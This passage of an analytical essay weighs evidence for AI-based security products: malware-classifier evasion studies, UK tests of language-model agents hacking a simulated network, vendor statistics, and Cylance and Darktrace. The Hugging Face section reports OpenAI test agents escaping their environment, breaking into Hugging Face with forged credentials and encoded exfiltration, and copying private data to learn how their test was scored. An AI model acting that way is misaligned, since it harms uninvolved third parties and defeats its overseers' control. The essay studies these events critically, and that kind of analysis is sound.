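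Three files evaded the byte-sequence model and 20 evaded MalConv, while the commercial products each missed between 130 and 783. Evasions of the commercial products kept rising as alterations accumulated, but evasions of the models stopped rising after three or four alterations. Retrying at random therefore added almost no evasions against the models, and the table above would have greatly overstated the danger to them.

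This is evidence for the vendors' general approach, but it is less useful for judging their products. The researchers excluded products sold as mainly machine learning or AI, so the test did not include Cylance, though it may have included Cylance's competitors. They also switched off the cloud features that could have uploaded their files, which may have made the commercial products less effective.

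The two models also wrongly flagged 7.9% and 9.3% of harmless files. In a company whose computers handle a million files a month, that would mean roughly 79,000 or 93,000 false alarms. A model that flags files this readily is naturally harder to evade, but the threshold for flagging probably doesn't fully explain the models' results, since the commercial product with 783 misses also flagged 5.7% of harmless files.

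Fleshman and colleagues also ran a test that could have settled the argument over packers at Cylance's demonstrations, but they ran it on their own models. When they packed harmless files with a common tool, the byte-sequence model's false positive rate rose from 8% to 25%, and MalConv's from 9% to 32%. Both models had partly learned to treat packing as a sign of malware. None of the four commercial products flagged more than 7% of the packed harmless files, but three missed about 40% of the packed malware.

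The models did worst on an unfamiliar kind of attack. The researchers used a published tool to hide malicious code inside 13,560 harmless programs. The byte-sequence model flagged 14.9% of the programs before infection and 15.3% after, so the hidden code made almost no difference. Three of the commercial products did no better. The fourth flagged 11% before infection and 33% after, and the researchers suspected that its maker had prepared for this particular tool.

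A new model trained on examples of infected and uninfected programs told the two apart with 97.6% accuracy, so the method could learn to detect the attack once it had examples. The need for examples counts against the strongest version of the claim that a model recognises malware it has never seen, because a new way of hiding code is much harder to recognise than a new variant of a known family.

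### An attacker that learns

Two years later, MalConv did far worse against a program that Song, Li and colleagues built for *MAB-MALWARE* (2020). The program alters malicious files and learns from whether the detector flags them. It has no other information about the detector. Three of the paper's six authors worked for the antivirus company Avast.

The program estimates how often each possible alteration succeeds by keeping a tally that starts at one success and one failure. If an alteration then succeeds three times and fails once, its tally is four to two, and its estimated success rate is 4/6, or 67%. To choose an alteration, the program draws a random value for each one from a probability distribution (a beta distribution) based on its tally, and picks the highest draw. The distribution is wide for an alteration with few tries and narrows as results accumulate, so the program mostly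 uses what has worked but still tries the others. If it always chose the highest estimate, it would give up too early on alterations that had been unlucky. After each success, the program removes the alterations that made no difference and records a success only for those that remain.

In tests on 5,000 malicious files, this program evaded MalConv for 97.7% of the files the model had originally detected, and evaded EMBER, a model built from decision trees, for 74.4%. In another test on 1,000 files, it evaded the static scanners of three leading commercial products 32% to 48% of the time.

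MalConv missed 2% of altered files in the 2018 experiment. That figure isn't exactly comparable with Song and colleagues' result, because the two groups used different trained copies of the model and somewhat different alterations. But the 2018 group also tried an attacker that learned, and reported that learning made no difference. Song and colleagues found the same when they reran the older learning method, and attributed it to a search that was too large and to the method crediting alterations that did nothing. The earlier result therefore partly reflected a weak attack. A detector's measured resistance is only as informative as the best attack anyone has tried on it, and this limits what vendors can conclude when they rely on an internal team to break their models.

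Learning helped much less against the commercial products. It raised the evasion rate by 8 to 9% over random choice for two of them and by almost nothing for the third, which the researchers thought relied mainly on signatures. More than 80% of the files that evaded one research model also evaded the other, but under 7% carried over between the research models and the commercial products. Practising on a free public model would therefore help an attacker little against a commercial product, and the attacker would need a copy of the product itself. Copies were fairly easy to get in 2020, as the researchers used free versions with default settings.

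The study also casts some doubt on earlier evasion figures, because an altered file that no longer works is not a successful evasion. Song and colleagues checked a toolkit from the earlier work that had supplied the 2018 experiment's alterations, and found that 63% of the altered files failed to run or behaved differently, compared with under 4% for their own versions. Some of the files counted as evading commercial products in 2018 may therefore have been broken, as some of Cylance's demonstration samples were.

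### When the altered file runs

All the figures so far come from classifying files before they run. A file that gets past the static classifier still has to get past behavioural detection, and this is vendors' best reply to the evasion studies.

In a small test, Song and colleagues altered 30 ransomware samples until static scanners missed them, then ran them on machines with each of three commercial products. Two products blocked the ransomware when it ran. The third let all 30 samples encrypt the machine's files and display their ransom demands, but it was working offline, and its online version detected every sample.

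Thirty samples are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent in the products that did well. The researchers also disguised only what the ransomware files looked like, not what the ransomware did. Even so, the results suggest that the 32% to 48% evasion rates greatly overstate how often an attacker would have succeeded. The product that failed offline shows that an AI detector on a computer may depend on a service elsewhere, and an attacker might be able to cut that connection.

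Song and colleagues suggested that vendors might reasonably tolerate weak static models if other parts of the product caught what those models missed. Vendors may also have tolerated them because of pressure to avoid false alarms. Cylance, for example, had exempted some families of legitimate programs to reduce false alarms, and the 2019 bypass exploited that exemption.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) make a more general case for relying on other defences. Raff also co-wrote the 2018 experiment. A robust model, one that is hard to fool, can need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and is usually less accurate on ordinary data. If all errors are equally harmful, a robust model is the better choice only when it loses less accuracy than A × p, where A is the normal model's accuracy and p is the share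 of inputs that come from attackers. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs come from attackers, the robust model would have to be at least 94.05% accurate.

For antivirus software, the result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error. In the earlier example of a million files with 100 malicious ones, p is 0.01%, so a robust model would be worthwhile only if it lost less than 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack cost 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss would rise to about 8.6 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. They also address their recommendation to the average company, whereas a security vendor can spread the cost of one robust model over all its customers. Their advice to look outside the model for protection is still sound,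 and the CERT Coordination Center gave similar advice in 2019 when it recommended using signatures, rules and network checks alongside machine learning.

### Zero Energy

The program that beat MalConv could only choose from a short list of changes to a file. Language-model agents can now attempt a whole intrusion, planning each step and recovering when something fails. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from testing three OpenAI models as intruders on Zero Energy, the hardened network mentioned in the discussion of product tests.

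Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The models started connected to the network but without login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault.

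Zorz reported a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, against $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Retrying is cheap at these prices. If better defences cut GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate to one in ten, an attacker would need 22 independent tries for a 90% chance of at least one success. Those tries would cost about $3,700 in total if failed runs cost the same as successful ones. This estimate assumes that nobody notices the failures, which would be optimistic in a well-monitored network.

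Models have improved quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range from the institute, with weak defences and a deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed on Zero Energy, although the institute said it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. A company that had tested Zero Energy against GPT-5.6 Sol could have concluded that the network was safe, but that conclusion would have been wrong before the end of the year.

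Several features of the experiment favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would be less helpful to a criminal. Some Windows protections were off because they worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. In effect, the models started as intruders already inside the network, so the results are better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to break into one. The institute plans to test attacks from inside and outside the network separately.

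The network was also small and had no cloud systems or real users. This left less to search, but it may have made the task harder by leaving fewer ways in. The AI Security Institute regards the results as a minimum because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model might improve them.

The network had automated endpoint protection, but all 23 completed Astra runs still succeeded. This is evidence against relying on automatic blocking alone. Zorz does not name the product or report what it blocked or flagged, so the result can't be attributed to a particular vendor.

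The result also doesn't show that the product detected nothing, because the network had no SOC and no people or AI agents to respond to an alert. Vendors sell endpoint protection together with staff or agents who respond to alerts, so the institute tested only part of what a well-defended customer would have. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If the product raised a correct alert early in such a run, even a response that took tens of minutes could have stopped the intruder, provided that someone picked the alert out from the false ones.

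## Evidence from real intrusions, customers and investors

Zero Energy lacked some features of real intrusions, such as staff who can respond and plenty of ordinary activity for an attack to hide in. But real intrusions are harder to learn from than experiments, because usually only the victim and its suppliers know what the software flagged, and both have an interest in how the incident is described.

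### Cylance at the Office of Personnel Management

Cylance's work for the US government's personnel agency is one of the best-documented successes any vendor cites. Harkins's figure of more than 2,000 pieces of malware found in under ten days comes from that work.

The ten days were a clean-up after most of the harm was done. Intruders had spent months copying background-check files, personnel records and fingerprints before anyone noticed in April 2015. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) reports that they compromised the background-check data of 21.5 million people. Jeff Wagner, who ran the agency's IT security operations, told the committee's staff that Cylance carried out the quarantine on the agency's systems that April.

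The count of 2,000 comes from Cylance and does not appear in the passages that Harkins quoted from the committee's report. According to Brendan Koerner's 2016 account of the breach in *Wired*, the 2,000 items had nothing to do with the spies and ranged from adware to dormant viruses, while the spies' own malware was on fewer than ten machines. If so, the figure is less impressive than it sounds, though finding so much malware that the agency's earlier tools had missed still reflects well on the product.

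There is fairly good evidence that Cylance's software also helped to expose the spies. On 17 April 2015 Wagner emailed the agency's chief information officer that it was "their tool that found the Malware", according to FedScoop. Another witness told the committee that the malware was noticed because it was disguised as a file from McAfee, whose software the agency didn't use. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, rejected the majority's conclusions but also credited CylancePROTECT with the discovery. However, Dark Reading reports that the agency ran the product after it had already discovered malware on its systems.

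A second vendor claimed credit. CyTech Services (2016) announced that its product had identified unknown processes within 12 minutes during a demonstration on 21 and 22 April. The demonstration took place at least four days after Wagner's email, so CyTech can't have been first.

Cylance went further than the evidence when it advertised that its software was "key to halting data breach in progress". Bizety quotes the committee as praising Cylance's role "in responding to" the breach. The majority's view that faster deployment would have limited the damage is plausible, since software that recognised the malware in April 2015 might have recognised it months earlier. But the intruders might also have changed their malware once the product blocked it, as the attackers in the evasion experiments did. The majority was also building a case against the agency's management, which gave it a reason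 to believe that a quicker decision would have saved the data.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In his speech launching CrowdStrike's SafeMind, Kurtz said that security tools had recorded plenty of activity but had not raised enough alarm for anyone to page the administrators. He also said, as Alspach quotes him, that "the company was spared because of the agent's intent, not the defense."

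The first conclusion holds up, although Hugging Face's earliest account sounded more favourable to its tools. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that AI-assisted detection had first surfaced the attack, with a language model sorting the company's security data and the correlation of several signals revealing the compromise. Hugging Face published a fuller account eleven days later, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the IT firm noze, summarises the part about detection. It says that several layers of security software produced signals during the attack, but the signals' severity stayed too low and nobody put them together in time.

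The two accounts are compatible if the correlation came late. The timing probably contributed to any delay, since 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered took place on 11 July, a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Kurtz's second conclusion is about half right. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the software that scored their test worked. This supports Kurtz's view that the goal was narrow. An attacker who wanted to destroy or ransom Hugging Face's systems could have done much worse with the same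 access. But the researchers were studying the agents, so their work provides little evidence about how well Hugging Face defended itself.

Hugging Face's security team also did more than Kurtz implies in his summary. According to noze, the last recorded action came on Monday 13 July, after the team had cut network access. The agents' limited goal reduced the damage, and people ended the intrusion, but only after the agents had copied private data.

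Kurtz also told the conference that against attackers working at the speed of AI, "there's actually no time at all". The Hugging Face case doesn't fit this very well. By OpenAI's reconstruction, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several clusters. That is fast, but if an alert had reached a competent person within an hour, they would still have had about 12 hours to act. The delay that mattered was in getting the signal to staff, and an ordinary pager rule might have removed much of it.

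Some of the activity was hard to recognise, however. The agents moved around with stolen or forged credentials that the systems accepted as valid. They passed commands through well-known public services, which security software tends to trust, and encoded what they sent. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after working out the encoding.

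Kurtz's complaint that the defenders lacked frontier AI is partly justified. Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and did in hours what would usually take days. Defenders do need a model whose filters don't block this work, but in this case a free one was good enough for the analysis.

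OpenAI's side of the incident is harder to reconcile with Kurtz's explanation, because OpenAI had frontier AI and still responded late. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff that something was probing its research network. They traced the activity to agents taking the same hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, but it restarted the tests two days later. It connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it. The tool had found the activity in June, but people misjudged how serious it was. A better detection model might have produced a clearer alert.

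Kurtz had a commercial interest in the lesson, since SafeMind was the product that would supposedly close the gap. He also had an interest because OpenAI names CrowdStrike among the outside experts it used in its response. The claim that defenders lost because they lacked frontier AI is the weakest part of the argument and the part that sells SafeMind, so these interests matter more there than in his description of the alerts, which Hugging Face's own account supports.

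The case is useful evidence about the vendors' fourth claim, that AI agents can respond as fast as AI attackers act. An agent with permission to isolate machines might have contained the intrusion on Saturday, if it had detected the attack. But Hugging Face's disclosure does not name the security products that produced the signals, so the case is not evidence for or against any particular vendor.

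### Microsoft's figures

Vendors' annual threat reports should help, since single cases can be unrepresentative. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2026 covers July 2025 to June 2026. Markovic's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that the company expects attackers to benefit from AI first in the near term, leaving defenders to catch up. Microsoft's main reason is that finding software flaws has become much faster but repairing them hasn't, so it expects known but unrepaired flaws to pile up for several years.

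This forecast is more about flaws and repairs than about detection, and Microsoft doesn't think the attackers' advantage has to last. Microsoft (2026) writes in its own summary of the report that the same capabilities "can strengthen defense". It also names phishing-resistant login methods and tight control of privileged accounts as the best safeguards, neither of which depends on a model recognising an attack.

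According to the report, 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft's incident responders investigated began with phishing (tricking someone with a deceptive message), up from 7% a year earlier. Intruders exploited flaws in applications open to the internet in 24% of cases, up from 15%.

The phishing figures cover only intrusions serious enough for Microsoft's responders to investigate, so they leave out all the messages that filters stopped. They also don't separate messages written with AI from the rest. The rise in phishing therefore can't show that AI-written messages are beating AI filters.

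Suppose criminals send 100,000 phishing messages to Microsoft's customers in one year and a million in the next, and 23 messages lead to intrusions in each year. If responders investigate 100 intrusions each year, phishing accounts for 23% of them in both years, even though the filters have become ten times better at stopping each message.

The year-on-year comparison may also be unreliable. Microsoft's previous report attributed 28% of breaches to phishing and social engineering, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily*, but the new report gives 7% for phishing in the earlier period. The older category was evidently broader, or covered a different set of cases. Phishing fell from 28% to 23% if the two reports' headline figures are compared, but more than tripled, from 7% to 23%, according to the new report alone.

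### CrowdStrike's figures

The fall in CrowdStrike's average breakout time from 62 to 29 minutes probably reflects faster attackers, but better defence could account for some of it. An intrusion has a breakout time only if the intruder reaches a second machine, so the average excludes attacks that defenders stop on the first machine. Suppose four intruders would break out after 10, 20, 60 and 150 minutes, an average of 60. If defenders learn to remove anyone still on the first machine after 45 minutes, only the two fastest intruders break out and the average falls to 15, even though no one has attacked faster. This effect can't explain the 27-second breakout of 2025, because removing slow cases doesn't change the fastest one.

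CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, which covers the year to 30 June, counts automated attacks for the first time, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). Previous editions counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, so later figures will be harder to compare with earlier ones. The change is reasonable, because automated attacks are much of what people now worry about, but any jump in the next few years will be partly due to the wider definition.

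According to the same report, AI agents trigger detection leads at 2.5 times the rate of humans. A lead is activity worth investigating that may turn out to be harmless. Many companies now run their own AI agents, which may do unusual things for legitimate reasons, so the figure doesn't measure how many attacks come from AI.

On 2 December 2026, Kurtz told CNBC that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026) does not define "AI-assisted". The term could cover anything from a criminal polishing an email with a chatbot to AI agents running the whole intrusion, which are very different problems for a detector. The figure also covers only a single month. Most importantly, it does not show how often the AI-assisted attacks succeeded. If CrowdStrike caught them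 as often as other attacks, the figure would be consistent with defenders keeping up.

### What vendors can't see

Vendors have large amounts of data, but it comes from their own customers and the victims who hire them. Companies that choose to pay for CrowdStrike, for example, may have better defences than most companies or attract more determined attackers.

Missed attacks are a more serious problem. A product logs each attack it blocks, but an attack it misses may go undiscovered for months or forever. Suppose a product blocks 990 of 1,000 attacks, and customers eventually discover two of the ten it missed. The vendor can honestly report that it stopped 990 of 992 known attacks, or 99.8%, when the true figure is 99% and eight of the ten failures remain unknown. Laboratory tests avoid this problem because the testers know how many attacks they launched, so the tests remain useful despite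 their faults.

Both alarm and reassurance can sell products. Cylance sold reassurance in 2017. Kurtz, by contrast, told CNBC that the threat environment was "probably the worst that I've seen in my career", then cited CrowdStrike's growth. The company's quarterly revenue had risen 28% to $1.58 billion, and Thoelcke reports that its shares had more than doubled since the start of the year. Another vendor, Mitiga, modelled the Hugging Face attack against its own platform and published its own scores in *Hugging Face Agentic Attack*.

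The warnings may still be true. Kurtz told CNBC that customers without an advance contract were waiting in line for help with incidents, and CrowdStrike's profit margin on professional services had fallen from 24% to 16%. If he is right about the queue, many attacks are getting past existing defences. Admissions that harm the speaker, such as OpenAI's account of the June alert, deserve more weight than either kind of sales pitch.

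### The accusations against Darktrace

Investors have made some of the harshest criticisms of machine-learning security companies, mostly of Darktrace, which listed in London in 2021. That October, the stockbroker Peel Hunt recommended selling Darktrace's shares. Some customers the broker had interviewed used the phrase "snake oil".

The customers' criticism comes closest to evidence about detection, because customers at least see the alerts. But it is still weak evidence. A handful of unnamed customers can't establish how often a product works, and even a well-informed customer sees only part of its performance. Customers might call a product snake oil because they are tired of false alarms, even if it would catch a real intruder, or be happy with a product that had missed one without their knowing it.

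ShadowFall, an investment firm known for short selling, used the phrase "watery-thin" in its criticism of Darktrace. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later for less, so it profits if its damaging report pushes the price down, whether or not the report is right. Short sellers do sometimes expose frauds, and the prospect of profit funds research that few others would do. But outsiders can't check a phrase like "watery-thin" because it isn't a measurement.

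The most detailed criticism came from Quintessential Capital Management, a New York hedge fund with a short position in Darktrace. In January 2023 it published a report alleging that Darktrace had inflated its revenue, partly through dubious sales involving resellers. Darktrace denied the allegations and hired the accounting firm EY to review its accounts. In July 2023 Darktrace announced that EY had found some errors and inconsistencies, but nothing that materially affected its financial statements.

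Darktrace commissioned and paid for the review, so it had a conflict of interest too. But EY had a reputation to protect, and its findings are a reasonable answer to the claim that the accounts were seriously wrong. EY wasn't hired to test whether Darktrace's software finds intruders, and its findings have no bearing on that. Quintessential's allegations had little bearing on it either, because a company's contracts and bookkeeping don't show how well its product works.

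### What the buyers paid

In November 2018, BlackBerry agreed to buy Cylance for $1.4 billion in cash. In December 2024, it agreed to sell Cylance's endpoint security business to Arctic Wolf, another security company, for $160 million in cash, before adjustments, and about 5.5 million Arctic Wolf shares. The cash was about 11% of what BlackBerry had paid. Arctic Wolf was privately held, so outsiders couldn't easily value the shares.

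The collapse in Cylance's price is weak evidence about how well its "future-proof" protection detected attacks. A buyer pays for expected profits, which depend on sales staff, competitors' prices, customer losses and how well the new owner runs the business. By 2024 Cylance's rivals also offered machine learning, so its model could have lost most of its commercial value without becoming less accurate. The price does suggest that buyers no longer thought the technology gave Cylance much of an advantage over its competitors, but that is a separate question from how well it worked against attackers.

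A security company's price doesn't show how many intruders its software has missed. If the fall in Cylance's price counted against its detection, Darktrace's sale in 2024 would have to count in favour of Darktrace's. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo paid about $5.3 billion, well above what Darktrace was worth when it listed, even though the "snake oil" remark and Quintessential's report had already appeared. But Thoma Bravo was buying a growing business, and the price could reflect that growth whether or not the software detected intruders well.
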